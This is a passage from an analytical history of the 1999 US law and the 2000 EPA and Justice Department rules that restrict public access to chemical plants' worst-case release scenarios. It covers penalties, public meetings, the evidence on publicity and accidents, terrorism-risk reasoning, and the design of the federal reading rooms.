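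Officials could get the information only for "official use", which the Act defines as work relevant to preventing, planning for or responding to accidental releases. EPA's examples included making zoning decisions and choosing which plants to inspect or plan for first. Displaying the filed pages in a public education campaign did not count, even for an agency whose job included educating the public. Giving them to a private party in a lawsuit over an accident did not count either, though court staff might see them because they were also officials. EPA had to notify every covered person who received the information of these limits and the penalties.

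State and local officials could share their own state's plans with officials in that state and neighbouring ones. An official in Ohio, for example, could send Ohio's plans to Indiana but not to Texas. This was more an inconvenience than a barrier, because any official could ask EPA for the same plans. The provision did keep bulk copies from circulating among thousands of offices.

The Act required EPA to set up a system for qualified researchers within 180 days. It did not define "qualified", except to say that it included researchers from industry and public interest groups. Lautenberg said EPA could judge whether researchers were qualified but could not turn them away for their politics or their likely findings.

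The law was less clear about what researchers could publish. The general provision on form would have let them report the facts about a named plant in their own words, but the provision on researchers forbids them to disseminate "any portion" of what they receive. In January 2001 EPA was still asking for comments on three options: a ban on publishing the data for named plants, a cap on how many plants a researcher could name, and no restriction. The agency noted that much useful safety research had not named any plants. But some public interest groups wanted to identify the plants with the best and worst records, so a study without names would have been of little use to them.

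The read-only database raised a similar problem. The Act limits the number of plants for which a person may see paper copies, but sets no such limit for the database. Naming the plants in the database would let visitors look up as many as they liked, making the limit on paper copies much less effective, while omitting the names would prevent residents from looking up the plant near them. The Act does not settle whether the database should name plants, and EPA asked for comments on this in the same notice.

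### Fines without prison

The criminal fine for breaking the rules is up to $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organisation, with no prison term. A violation involving several plants counts as a separate offence for each one, and fines for one person or organisation cannot exceed $1 million in a calendar year. A separate federal provision that ties fines to financial loss applies only if the official knew the loss would occur.

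At $5,000 a plant, an individual would reach the $1 million cap after 200 plants. Without the cap, the maximum fine for releasing the full database of 15,000 plants would have been $75 million. The cap therefore reduced the maximum fine per plant most for very large disclosures, which were the FBI's main worry. But even $1 million would ruin most officials, so the cap may not have weakened the deterrent much.

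The offence also has to be wilful, which EPA and the Department of Justice took to mean that the official knew the disclosure was unlawful. The House removed a lesser offence that the Senate had included for "knowing" violations, with fines of up to $5,000 a plant, capped at $100,000 a year. That offence could have covered an official who deliberately handed over the pages but did not realise it was illegal.

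EPA's first fact sheet on the Act left out most of these protections. It mentioned criminal penalties of up to $1 million for unauthorised disclosure, but not the $5,000 limit or the requirement of wilfulness. This cannot have reassured local officials who already feared prosecution. The August 2000 rule added civil liability. Giving OCA information to the public can bring criminal and civil penalties, while giving it to an official who is not entitled to it brings only civil ones.

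### What stayed public

The Act excludes a plan's executive summary from OCA information, so officials could distribute the summaries freely. A plant's estimates of how far a release could reach and how many people it could affect were therefore in general circulation only if its summary included them.

A plant could also release its own sections 2 to 5. If it did so without restriction, officials could distribute them too. The owner had to notify EPA, which had to keep a public list of such plants. One company gave out diskettes and paper copies of its plan at an LEPC meeting in October 1999, and later asked EPA about them. EPA replied that this counted as unrestricted release because the company had set no conditions on their use.

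State law was potentially a much larger exception. The Act overrides state laws that conflict with it, so a resident could not use a state's freedom-of-information law to get a copy of the federal form. But a state could require plants to report the same data under its own law, build a database and post it online, without telling EPA or the FBI. Congress deliberately left states this power, and Dingell defended it as letting each state legislature weigh security against the value of the information. If enough states had used it, they could lawfully have put most of the national database online.

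### The public meeting

While the public waited for the rules, most plants had to hold a public meeting by 1 February 2000 on what their plans meant for the local area, including a summary of their OCAs. The requirement covered every plant with a Program 2 or Program 3 process and exempted plants with only Program 1 processes. Plants could hold joint meetings, and a meeting held in the year before the Act also counted if it had covered the same information. Small businesses, broadly those with up to 100 employees and low emissions, could post a written summary in a public place instead.

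The owner then had until 5 June 2000 to certify to the director of the FBI that the plant had held the meeting or posted the summary. EPA could ask a federal court to order a plant to comply.

The Act required "reasonable public notice" of the meeting but set no minimum attendance. EPA and the FBI suggested in a notice that plants announce it on the radio, in a newsletter or with utility bills, but left the details to each plant. The company decided how to summarise its worst case. Residents could ask questions, but without the plan's OCA sections they had no easy way to check the answers. The duty to hold a meeting applied only once, and a plant that came under the programme after 21 June 1999 did not have to hold one.

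### Duties Congress set for later

Before issuing the rules, the President had to assess both the added risk of crime from posting OCA information online and the incentives that public disclosure gave plants to prevent accidents.

The Attorney General had to send Congress an interim report within a year and a full one within three years. The full report had to examine how vulnerable a sample of plants was to criminals and terrorists, how well they were guarded, and how secure the chemicals were in transport. It also had to consider whether EPA's accident rules had led plants to adopt safer designs. Lautenberg hoped this would show Congress to what extent an inherently safe plant was the best protection against crime. The government could withhold material collected for the study if releasing it would threaten national security.

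Within six years, the President had to re-evaluate the rules and, if he left them unchanged, publish a notice explaining why. Lautenberg said the review should repeat both assessments, but the Act does not require this. The Act also sets no consequence for missing the deadlines for the review or the Attorney General's reports, though missing the deadline for the rules would have ended the restrictions.

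## The two government assessments of April 2000

The 1999 Act required two assessments. In January 2000 President Clinton assigned the one on crime to the Department of Justice and the one on accident prevention to EPA. Both agencies finished in April and based their proposed rule of 27 April on the results.

EPA could not yet observe the effect of disclosure, because plants had filed their plans only ten months earlier and few people outside government had seen the OCA sections. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) therefore relies mostly on evidence from other programmes, above all the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

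### The accident record

In their plans, 1,086 plants reported a total of 1,913 accidents that occurred between mid-1994 and mid-1999. The accidents killed 33 people, injured about 8,300 and led some 221,000 to evacuate or shelter indoors. EPA estimated that they cost about $650 million a year. Roughly 94 percent of this was damage to the plants' own property and lost production, which companies already had good reason to avoid. EPA assumed that lost production cost twice as much as the property damage.

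None of the deaths was offsite, but in January 2000 an ammonia leak at an ice-making plant in Davie, Florida, contributed to the death of a 70-year-old neighbour with emphysema and heart disease. According to EPA, this was the first known US case of exposure to a toxic release contributing to an offsite death.

Almost 80 percent of the accidents had happened at plants that EPA believed were subject to OSHA's process safety standard, and the yearly number of accidents in those industries had stayed fairly level. EPA concluded that regulation alone was not enough. EPA could not tell whether the standard had made accidents less frequent, because there was no list of the plants the standard covered.

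Some commenters on the proposed rule objected that these figures overstated the problem because they did not account for what EPA's 1996 rule had achieved. EPA and the Department of Justice replied in August that they had used the most current accurate data. That was reasonable, but the objection still holds, because accident data from 1994 to 1999 could not show how many accidents would remain for publicity to prevent once the 1996 rule was fully in force.

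### Whether publicity had cut emissions

Reported TRI emissions fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1997, although industrial production grew. EPA accepted that publicity was only one cause. Some companies had changed how they estimated their emissions, and others had realised that they were throwing away valuable materials.

To see whether publicity affected emissions, EPA searched newspapers and trade journals for companies that reporters had repeatedly named as the country's worst polluters. It found seven and compared their emissions with the national trend and with emissions in their own industries.

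| Company | Fall in emissions and transfers, 1990 to 1996 | Fall in its industry |
|---|---|---|
| Inland Steel | 95% | 5.2% |
| Kennecott | 90% | 5.2% |
| Monsanto | 84% | 51% |
| American Cyanamid | 83% | 51% |
| IMC-Agrico | 82% | 51% |
| DuPont | 73% | 51% |
| 3M | 65% | 51% |

All seven beat the national figure of 43 percent, even though their figures cover six years and the national figure covers nine. EPA called the exercise informal and warned that it was not a robust statistical analysis.

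Its main weakness is how the companies got on the list. Newspapers had named them because their emissions were very large, and such companies may have cheap ways to cut emissions that others lack, as EPA acknowledged. Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a thousand plants each release 100 tons in a typical year but 150 in a bad one. A newspaper that lists the worst plants of 1990 will pick those that had a bad year. In a typical later year the same plants will release 100 tons, a third less, even if the list had no effect on them.

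Chance of this kind is unlikely to explain falls of 65 to 95 percent across whole companies, but it could more easily explain the cuts at individual plants that EPA also studied. Three Louisiana fertiliser plants increased their emissions by 71 to 126 percent in the early 1990s, when local papers were already criticising them, and then cut them by 68 to 94 percent by 1994. If EPA measured those cuts from the peak, one of the three, Arcadian Fertilizer, finished about 37 percent below its starting point, a smaller fall than the nearly 50 percent for Louisiana as a whole.

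EPA wrote that every plant with repeated bad press in its own state had reduced its emissions and that comparable plants had not. But its own appendix shows that Asarco's smelting plant in East Helena, Montana, which the press had called the state's top emitter since 1990, increased its emissions by 12 percent. EPA also named comparison plants for only three of the nine criticised plants, and those comparison plants were far smaller. It matched a DuPont plant in Tennessee that released or transferred tens of millions of pounds a year with a Georgia plant that handled about one million.

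Commenters complained about these mismatches. The agencies replied that differences in chemical processes within an industry would not affect the results. That is hard to accept, because a plant with one very large waste stream may be able to remove most of it in a single step. The DuPont plant made nearly all of its 97 percent cut between 1994 and 1995.

Two of EPA's cases are more persuasive than the averages. After Montana newspapers criticised Exxon's Billings refinery in 1991 for releasing xylene, a toxic solvent, the refinery cut its xylene releases by 86 percent and its total releases by 64 percent, while emissions from Exxon's plants as a whole stayed the same. When the first TRI figures came out, Monsanto's chief executive promised a 90 percent reduction. These cases make it plausible that publicity influenced some companies. Later econometric studies examined how much it influenced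 the average company.

### Whether publicity had cut accidents

Several commenters thought the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) was the wrong comparison because it records routine, lawful emissions, while the off-site consequence analysis (OCA) describes hypothetical accidents. EPA and the Department of Justice answered that they had chosen TRI to see what people do with data that is easy to get and understand. That answer supports the prediction that people would use OCA information, but gives little support to the prediction that plants would then have fewer accidents, for which EPA had separate evidence.

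EPA counted the accidental releases that companies in Massachusetts, Connecticut, New Jersey and Virginia had reported to the federal government. Using the same reporting threshold throughout, it found that releases of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell from 210 in 1990 to 67 in 1999. Oil spills and transport accidents, which companies had to tell the public much less about, showed no similar decline. The four states had about 1,760 oil spills in 1990 and 1,820 in 1999.

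This is a better test than the seven companies because it concerns accidents and has a comparison group that experienced the same economic growth. But OSHA's standard, which covered chemical processes but not tanker lorries, was taking effect in the same years. New Jersey also accounts for 87 of the 143 fewer releases. The state had run its own accident prevention law since 1988, with yearly fees of $10,000 to $100,000, and more than two-thirds of the plants first registered under it had switched chemicals or reduced their stocks to escape it. Fewer than ten people or organisations had ever asked to see the plants' reports, so fees and regulation are a more likely cause of New Jersey's decline than publicity.

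Delaware and Nevada provided more direct evidence about the plans themselves. Plants there already complied with state accident laws, under which the public could see reports only on request. According to EPA, a number of these plants changed chemicals or cut their stocks to avoid filing a federal plan that anyone could read. They had already paid for most of the safety work, so EPA attributed the change to the prospect of publicity. This inference is sensible, but it rests on conversations with two state officials, and EPA did not give a count. Some plants may also have simply wanted to avoid a second set of paperwork.

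### Who used the information

The figures on use all support easy access. RTK-Net, a website run for right-to-know campaigners and researchers, published the TRI data without explaining it. Scorecard, which Environmental Defense launched in April 1998, ranked each plant within its county, its state and the country, and explained the health effects of its chemicals.

| Information | How a reader got it | Use |
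|---|---|---|
| Local chemical inventories | By asking a local emergency planning committee (LEPC) | About 3,500 requests a year |
| RTK-Net | Online, as raw data | 240,000 searches a year |
| Risk management plans without the OCA | Online, from EPA | About 23,000 page views a month |
| Scorecard | Online, ranked and explained | About 600,000 page views a month |

No plausible correction for the differences between page views, searches and requests would close a gap this wide, even though one visitor can generate dozens of page views. Only about half of the state and local bodies holding the inventories advertised them, and in one survey 41 percent of LEPCs had received no enquiries in a year.

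Looking up information about a plant also does not by itself make the plant safer. Scorecard let visitors send a free fax to a company, and its first two million visitors sent about 5,000 faxes, or one for every 400 visitors.

EPA also worked out how many plans a reader would need. In 82 percent of the counties that had plants, ten plans would be enough for a resident to see every plant in the county. But Harris County, Texas, had 201 plants, and comparing a local ammonia user with all the others would require about 7,500 sets of results.

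The public meetings that the 1999 Act required had mostly gone badly. EPA had not surveyed them, but a few plants had reported back. A large public agency in California held seven meetings in three counties, advertised each one twice in the local paper and mailed 500 to 1,000 invitations to homes within a mile. On average, two to five people came. Only one person attended the last meeting, which was on a Friday night. But 500 people came to a joint meeting for several plants in Henderson, Nevada, where residents were already interested because there had been two major chemical accidents in 11 years.

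Companies were more successful when they went to places where people already gathered. In 1994 chemical companies in the Kanawha Valley of West Virginia explained their worst-case scenarios at booths in a shopping centre on a Saturday. Nobody panicked, though some had feared people would, and residents later formed groups that pressed the companies to discuss using less toxic substances.

Officials could have passed on the data, but EPA did not know of any who had, and few had asked for it. Several state officials and LEPC members told EPA that they would rather not hold the information, in case an accidental disclosure led to a criminal fine, although the Act punished only wilful disclosure. EPA called this a chilling effect but had no count of the officials affected. The source its main text cited for the effect was a conversation with Timothy Gablehouse, the Colorado planner who had testified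 to the House, and the small number of requests fits his account.

There had also been no requests for the interim version of the data, which omitted plant names. EPA took this as a sign that the version was of little use. Low awareness may also explain it, since EPA described the data as available on request in one part of its assessment but said in another that it was still consulting on how to provide them.

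### The Blue Plains sewage plant

EPA's best example of publicity having an effect was Blue Plains, the sewage treatment plant that serves Washington, DC. The plant disinfected its water with chlorine, which arrived by rail, and then removed the chlorine with sulphur dioxide, another toxic gas. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plants Fail to Cut Hazards as Concerns of Terrorism Grow*, a study the city commissioned in 1991 had already recommended bleach, which is safer.

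In October 1999 the Washington Post described worst-case scenarios at several local plants. Blue Plains had voluntarily put the details of its scenario in its executive summary. Over the following weeks the Post printed a map of the area at risk, explained what the gases do to people and reported apparent problems with the plant's safeguards. The mayor and the water authority immediately promised to fix the problems. EPA reported that by the spring the authority had improved security and planned to replace chlorine a year and a half earlier than intended.

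Hsu (2001) reported in the Washington Post that the chlorine was still there on 11 September 2001, when managers, with the Pentagon burning across the river, realised that they had ten rail cars of toxic chemicals and that a rupture in any one could kill thousands of people. Ridgley (2004), in *Water Woes in a Post 9/11 World*, counts seven cars of chlorine, which matches Hsu's total if the other three held sulphur dioxide. The site is four miles from the Capitol. Managers doubled security within hours, and the next morning engineers were asking how to get rid of the stock. Over eight weeks they moved out up to 900 tons of the two chemicals in guarded tanker cars that travelled at night.

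Speaking for the plant, Hawkins told a House committee that a temporary system using sodium hypochlorite (bleach) and another liquid was running within 60 days of the attacks. The plant sped up work on the permanent system at the same time.

The case supports both sides of the argument. Newspaper articles brought the planned date of the change forward by a year and a half, so the Center for Effective Government is too harsh when it says the plant refused to change until 2001. But fear of an attack led the plant to convert in two months, after a study and a newspaper campaign had failed to bring that about in ten years. The speed of the conversion suggests that cost and engineering had not been the real obstacles.

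The case is weaker evidence in the dispute about a national database than EPA implied. The Post worked from one plant's public summary and its own reporting, and did not publish comparisons with similar plants outside the region. The 1999 Act allowed this kind of publicity if the plant had chosen to put its worst case in the summary.

### "One-stop shopping" for targets

The Department of Justice (2000) concluded in its 49-page assessment that there was a "real and credible" risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial chemical release. Summarising the reasoning in April, EPA and the Department of Justice wrote that terrorists increasingly wanted mass casualties but that chemical weapons were hard to make or buy, so blowing open an existing tank near a city might look easier. Some of the plants that had filed plans were also military or other federal sites, which terrorists preferred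 as targets.

Posting the OCA online would, in the department's phrase, provide "one-stop shopping" for anyone choosing among the 15,000 plants. The department divided the information into three groups, according to how much each would help an attacker:

- The distance a release would travel, the number of residents within it, the schools, hospitals and parks nearby, and any map. These would let an attacker compare plants and choose the most damaging one.
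- The chemical, the quantity, the rate and length of the release, and the kind of failure behind it. These gave a rough idea of how to cause a release.
- The safety measures that would limit a release. Much of this was already public in other sections of the plan.

The items the department classed as most dangerous are also the ones residents can use to learn whether a plant could harm them. Publishing everything except those items would therefore have withheld most of what the public wanted to know.

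How people got the information mattered as much as what it contained. The Department of Justice thought that criminals would be less interested in data they could not obtain anonymously, and that the internet made monitoring impossible. EPA and the Department later added that criminals typically avoid the personal contact of asking an official. Paper copies that readers could take home were nearly as risky as online access, because anyone with a scanner could post them.

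The evidence for an actual threat was limited. No attacker had yet caused a chemical release at an American plant. The department cited two plots by domestic groups that the authorities had foiled in the previous two years. It also cited cases abroad, including in Bosnia, in which armies or terrorists had used explosives to release chemicals from industrial sites.

Some commenters called the examples irrelevant, because Bosnia had been at war and the American criminals had personal knowledge of the plants they targeted. The agencies replied that Bosnia showed such releases were possible and that the American cases showed criminals had considered causing them. Both replies are correct, but neither they nor the 1997 refinery plot show that an attacker would need a database. EPA made a similar point about an alleged plot to blow up a propane storage facility near Sacramento, California. The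 FBI had arrested two suspects before the company made its OCA public.

### Weighing two effects that nobody had measured

Neither agency quantified its side of the tradeoff, which several commenters considered a fundamental flaw. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that they had little time, that the OCA had never been public and so had no measurable effects, and that they had no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack. They also said they did not need statistics to decide how to distribute the information.

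They argued instead that a deliberate release was likely to be much worse than an accidental one, because an attacker would try to do as much damage as possible. They also argued that posting would create a danger immediately, while publicity would take time to make plants safer. EPA had predicted a significant reduction in accidents but had not found that this would offset the added risk of an attack.

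A 2004 estimate gives an idea of the scale they feared. The White House Homeland Security Council calculated that an attack rupturing a chlorine rail car in a city could kill up to 17,500 people, according to *Securing Wastewater Facilities*, a report by Congress's audit office.

Whether posting the scenarios does more harm than good depends on how much it raises the chance of an attack, as well as on how many people an attack would kill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 1,000 people and that posting adds one chance in 1,000 of such an attack each year. The expected toll is one death a year. Accidents at the plants had killed between six and seven people a year, so publicity would have to prevent about 15 percent of those deaths to break even. If posting instead adds one chance in 100, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, and preventing all six or seven accident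 deaths would not offset it. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth. Publicity could also save lives by making an accident on the scale of Bhopal less likely or by persuading plants to keep smaller stocks of chemicals.

The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because a benefit that takes five years to arrive may still outweigh an immediate harm if it then continues every year. Timing still matters because the government could release more information later if it turned out to be safe, but could not recall a database that people around the world had already downloaded. That is a good reason for caution when the benefit and the harm are both unknown, but it would justify withholding almost anything unless someone later checks whether the caution was necessary.

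### Other objections to the assessments

One commenter complained that the Justice Department had shown only that the data would help a terrorist, not that posting it would increase the risk. The agencies answered that posting the data would supply helpful information that was not otherwise available, which must increase the risk. This argument establishes that the risk would increase, but not by how much.

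Others argued, as in 1999, that similar information was already public. The agencies replied, much as the FBI had, that nobody had collected it in one place. This is mostly right, but the agencies weakened their argument by acknowledging in the same notice that some organisations had already published their own databases of worst cases. These were less accurate than the OCA, but might have been accurate enough for an attacker looking for a large target.

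Another commenter pointed out that baseball schedules and stadium capacities would also help a terrorist find a crowd. The agencies correctly replied that a chemical plant can itself serve as the weapon, whereas an attacker has to bring one to a stadium.

Some critics wanted tighter restrictions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) warned that activists would probably post the information online themselves. After the final rule came out, Logomasini argued in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, an opinion piece the institute republished, that the rule might well guarantee internet posting. The agencies had considered the danger that readers would copy the data by hand. They thought that turning handwritten notes into a database would take a great deal of work, and that people would trust the notes less than a government document. Both points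 are fair, although pooled requests would have spread the work.

The agencies had most trouble with an objection from supporters of disclosure, who called it arbitrary to propose making people travel to a federal reading room when EPA had found that people rarely use information that is hard to get. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that the law required them to act on both assessments together, which is a good legal answer. They also predicted that the OCA information would attract more readers than the LEPC inventories had, because EPA's website would tell people where to find it and its figures needed no further calculation. But the Californians who stayed away from the seven public meetings had been invited by post, and the meetings were within a few miles of their homes, which suggests that telling people where to find information may not be enough to make them go.

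## How the reading rooms were set up in August 2000

On 4 August 2000, EPA and the Department of Justice issued a rule requiring at least 50 federal reading rooms across the United States and its territories. The agencies planned about one room per state, with more in states that had many plants, such as California and Texas, and expected to open them by the end of the year. They had changed several parts of the design in response to 68 written comments on their April proposal and nine speakers at a hearing in May.

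### A visit to a reading room

Suppose a resident near the invented plant with the five-mile circle wants to compare its worst case with those of four similar plants in other states. Some reading rooms keep the files on site, so she can walk in. For the others, she has to call a toll-free number at least three days ahead and give her name, her telephone number and the names of the plants. A central office then makes an appointment and sends paper copies to the room. The office does not keep her details after the appointment date.

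The visitor shows photo identification issued by a federal, state or local government agency, such as a driving licence or passport. The April proposal did not require a photo, but some commenters wanted staff to be able to check that the ID belonged to the person showing it. She then signs a sheet and certifies that she has not seen OCA information for more than ten plants that month. The certificate carries a warning that a false statement may bring criminal penalties. To see information about the plant near her home, she must also prove where she lives or works, with a document such as a driving licence or pay slip. She still signs the sheet, but she needs no certificate because the limit of ten does not apply to local plants.

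A visitor reads sections 2 to 5 of each plan on paper and may take notes by hand, but may not remove, photocopy or otherwise mechanically reproduce the pages. She may return to reread the same plans that month, but may not use a second room to get around the monthly limit. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, a web page last updated in November 2025, describes nearly the same procedure.

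### Why visitors could copy by hand

Several commenters wanted tighter rules because visitors could copy the figures by hand and post them online. The agencies replied that Congress had guaranteed the public access to paper copies, and that this access would be worth much less if people had to rely on memory. They also pointed to the 1999 Act's provision for a read-only database, which forbids electronic and mechanical copying but does not mention copying by hand. They inferred that Congress had considered copying and chosen to ban only some kinds.

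The agencies refused to mail copies or let visitors take them home, because the copies could be scanned. EPA could have required proof that the requester lived at the delivery address, but the agencies thought a group could easily get around this by setting up a "phantom residence".

The most important figures for a plant fit on a few lines, so a reader could copy them by hand fairly quickly. If copying one plant's figures and typing them up took ten minutes, all 15,000 plants would take 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person and six weeks for ten people. The monthly limit was a much bigger obstacle to copying the whole database than the handwriting requirement.

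### The limit of ten plants

The 1999 Act left the agencies to decide in the rule how many plants a person could see. Some commenters suggested ten a year, while others thought that ten a month was arbitrary or too few for people in industrial areas. In their April proposal, the agencies had asked whether 20 would be better. They kept ten a month and pointed out that they could have allowed only one plant a month or even one a year.

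The agencies set the limit at ten plans a month based on EPA's finding that ten would cover every plant in 82 percent of the counties that had any. In most of these counties, residents could also read plans for some plants elsewhere in the same month.

The 82 percent is a share of counties rather than people, and the remaining counties included some large industrial ones. Under the April proposal, a resident of Harris County, Texas, would have needed 21 months to see the plans for all 201 plants in the county at a federal reading room. The agencies had hoped that local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) would fill this gap by showing people the plans for their own area, but commenters warned that many committees were inactive or had little money.

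The final rule therefore gave everyone a separate right to read some local plans at a federal reading room. It covered every plant in the area of the LEPC where the person lived or worked, and every plant outside that area whose vulnerable zone extended into it. These plants did not count towards the limit of ten. EHS Today's *Proposed Rule on Off-Site Consequences Information Attacked by Public Interest Groups* reports that Timothy Gablehouse, the Colorado planner, told the May hearing that plants in other states threatened some people in Colorado. The new right partly addressed his concern, because these residents could now read such a plant's plan in Colorado if its vulnerable zone extended into their LEPC's area.

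The change was much less helpful to people who wanted to compare plants nationally. At ten a month, one person would need more than 62 years to read the roughly 7,500 sets of results for ammonia users.

### What the limit could stop

Copying the whole database at ten plants a month would take

15,000 ÷ 10 = 1,500 person-months,

which is 125 years for one person or one year for 125 people. But campaigners could still pool their allowances. In June 2000 the Competitive Enterprise Institute warned that 1,000 volunteers could put everything online in less than two months, and its arithmetic was right.

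A well-organised group could have been faster, because the limit reset each calendar month. If 750 people had each read ten plans on the last working day of one month and ten more on the first working day of the next, they could have covered all 15,000 plants in two days. Each of the 50 rooms would have had only 15 visitors a day. Local plants did not count towards the limit, so the group might have needed fewer people.

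The limit could therefore stop one person or a small group from quickly building a national list. A campaign with several hundred members could still have done so, though it would have been hard to keep secret.

An attacker, however, might not have needed a national list. EPA already published each plant's name, address, chemicals and quantities, so an attacker could have chosen a few large stocks near cities and stayed within the allowance. The main protection against such a reader was the requirement to appear in person, show identification and sign. The agencies plausibly thought criminals would be reluctant to do this, but staff checked identification only by eye, as they did for any visitor to a federal building. A commenter had suggested a system for verifying identification, but the agencies decided it would cost too much.

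Staff also checked the monthly count by eye, looking for the visitor's name in the room's own sign-in sheets for that month, which were in date order. They had no list of visitors to other rooms, so someone willing to sign false certificates could have read ten plans in each of 50 rooms, or 500 a month, with little chance of being noticed at the time. Two commenters asked for a national database of visitors to prevent this. The agencies declined, but promised to examine a sample of sheets from several rooms later and then decide whether they needed a database.

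### What EPA put online and what it kept on paper

EPA had already posted the plans on its website without sections 2 to 5. The August rule added some items from those sections, chosen based on the Department of Justice's judgement of how much each would help an attacker. The final lists were the same as those in the April proposal.

| | Posted online | Kept offline |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Concentration and physical state | Name |
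| Release | Duration in the worst case | Type of accident, quantity, rate of release, and duration in the alternative scenario |
| Method | Wind speed, air stability, surrounding terrain, the model used, and the worst-case endpoint for flammables | The alternative-scenario endpoint for flammables |
| Safeguards | Passive and active systems that the plant took into account | |
| Consequences | | Distance to the endpoint, number of residents, public places and natural areas affected, and any map |

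EPA thus posted most of the assumptions behind each worst-case scenario but none of the results. For the invented plant, the website would have shown a ten-minute release in a wind of 1.5 metres per second. Almost every other plant with a toxic gas would have reported the same figures, because EPA's rules fix both. The website would have left out the amount released (90,000 pounds), the distance the gas travelled (five miles) and the number of people living within that distance (20,000).

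Some commenters said the items posted online would be meaningless without the rest. The agencies replied that people could use them to compare how plants reduced their risks. People could compare the safeguards, which differ from plant to plant, but much of that information was already public in other sections of the plan. The commenters were therefore largely right that the online items added little.

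Other commenters wanted the agencies to post at least the name of the chemical in each scenario. The agencies agreed that this would benefit the public but refused, citing "mosaic" concerns, meaning that items harmless on their own can become dangerous in combination. For example, if EPA had posted the release rate of 9,000 pounds a minute and the duration of ten minutes for the invented plant, anyone could have multiplied the two to get the quantity. With the quantity and the name of the chemical, they could have used EPA's own tables to estimate the distance.

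The case for omitting the chemical's name is weaker than for omitting the rate, because section 1 of the plan, which was online, already listed the plant's chemicals. If a plant had only one listed chemical, leaving its name out of the scenario concealed nothing. EPA was also already publishing records of chemicals together with their locations and did not propose to remove them, so some critics were wrong about what the proposal covered. Tom Natan, an environmental campaigner, told the hearing that the proposal treated any accessible record of this kind as a threat to national security, EHS Today reported.

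### Looking up an address

For people who only wanted to know whether they were at risk, the rule created the vulnerable zone indicator system, which EPA had to launch by 5 October 2000. Anyone in the United States could submit the address of a home, school or workplace online, by telephone or by post. They would learn whether the address might lie within the vulnerable zone of at least one plant, in either its worst-case or alternative scenario. Email replies would usually take up to two working days.

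People could learn from the system only that they "might" be in a zone, because each plant reported a single latitude and longitude, which could be for any point on its site. On a large site, this point could be some distance from the tank, so the circle on EPA's map could be slightly out of place. The agencies knew that some people outside a zone would be told they might be in one, but thought the system would still encourage people to find out more.

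The system did not name the plant or the chemical. A resident who received a positive answer got instructions for finding the names at federal reading rooms or through any state or local agency that chose to provide them. Several commenters objected that this would alarm people without telling them what they needed to know to act. The agencies agreed that people would want the names but were unwilling to give them to anonymous users.

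Some commenters feared that the answers would frighten people and lower property values. The agencies promised to display a notice explaining the limits of the data. They also dropped the original name, "risk indicator system", because risk includes probability, which the system did not take into account.

Another objection was that people could use the system to work out how far a plant's release would travel. The agencies said this was impossible because an answer did not show whether an address was close to the edge of a zone, but a series of answers for addresses around an isolated plant would give a rough idea of the distance. Doing this for thousands of plants would have taken tens of thousands of queries to a system that the agencies expected about 20,000 people a year to use. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, the system was still available in July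 2026.

### Local reading rooms and other sources

The rule also let LEPCs and other local bodies involved in chemical emergencies, such as fire, police and planning departments, open their own reading rooms. They could show anyone the plans for plants in the committee's area and for plants elsewhere whose zones extended into it. Visitors could take notes but not copies.

Local rooms did not have to check identification, keep records or limit how many plants a visitor could read about. They could admit people from elsewhere, such as someone thinking of buying a house in the area. Several commenters called this a loophole, because a visitor could read plans there without leaving a name. The agencies replied that most committees dealt with only a few plants and that extra checks might discourage them from taking part. Both points are reasonable, but the federal rooms' main safeguard against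 attackers was that visitors had to identify themselves, and an attacker interested in one city could stay anonymous by using a local room if there was one.

State agencies could also show visitors plans, but only those that the visitor's own local committee could have shown. They therefore had to check where each visitor lived or worked, which two state commissions and a local committee considered too burdensome. The federal agencies kept the limit because people could easily have built up a large collection of plans if state offices had shown every visitor every plan in the state.

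It was uncertain whether local reading rooms would open. A national organisation of fire officials strongly opposed having fire departments run them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association promised to encourage its members to help committees set them up. EPA offered each interested committee a free binder of all the plans that committee could show. EPA estimated that about 1,500 of the country's committees were active and that 1,000 would offer access by the third year.

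A resident could also ask a plant directly for its OCA section. EPA listed about 1,000 plants that had released theirs without restriction, but for security reasons it would not supply those sections itself.

In January 2001, EPA proposed putting the read-only database that the 1999 Act required on a computer at its Washington headquarters. The computer's ports and disk drives would be removed or disabled so that nobody could connect a printer. Its case would be locked, and either bolted to a desk or kept in a locked room. Visitors would be able to search by chemical or industry, but not by any item in the OCA sections, so they could not have searched for the plants with the most people nearby.

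### Travel, opening hours, privacy and cost

Many commenters said 50 rooms were too few, especially for people in large states or on low incomes. The agencies said they expected to open more than 50 and might move rooms to where demand was greatest. They would choose sites partly by population density and public transport, and most would be in cities with relatively large minority and low-income communities. This helped city residents somewhat, but people in rural areas would still have to travel far unless a local agency opened a room.

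In April the agencies had assumed that two people from each county would visit a federal reading room each year. That makes about 6,100 visits nationwide, or roughly ten a month at each of 50 rooms. They estimated that each visitor would spend five minutes signing in and showing identification, and did not count travel time.

At the hearing, John Chelan of Unison, a public interest group, said his organisation could provide a system for internet access that would prevent anonymous use. Readers would not have had to travel, and EPA and the Department of Justice could not immediately say why they were not pursuing the idea. One likely drawback is that a reader at home could have saved or photographed every page, and the agencies were worried about copying as well as anonymity.

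Several commenters asked for the rooms to open on evenings and weekends. The agencies replied that, because of cost, staffing and security, the rooms would be in federal buildings, which normally open only during business hours. They said they would explore other hours but did not commit to any, so many people with jobs would have had to take time off to read about a plant near their home.

Some commenters said that people might stay away rather than show identification to the government, and one asked what officials would do with the records. The agencies answered that they could not enforce a per-person limit without identifying visitors. They promised to use the sign-in sheets only to enforce the limit and for authorised law enforcement investigations, to keep them for no more than three years, and not to index them by name. This was a good answer to the question about the records. However,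 nobody indexed the sheets or combined them across rooms, which protected visitors' privacy but weakened enforcement of the limit.

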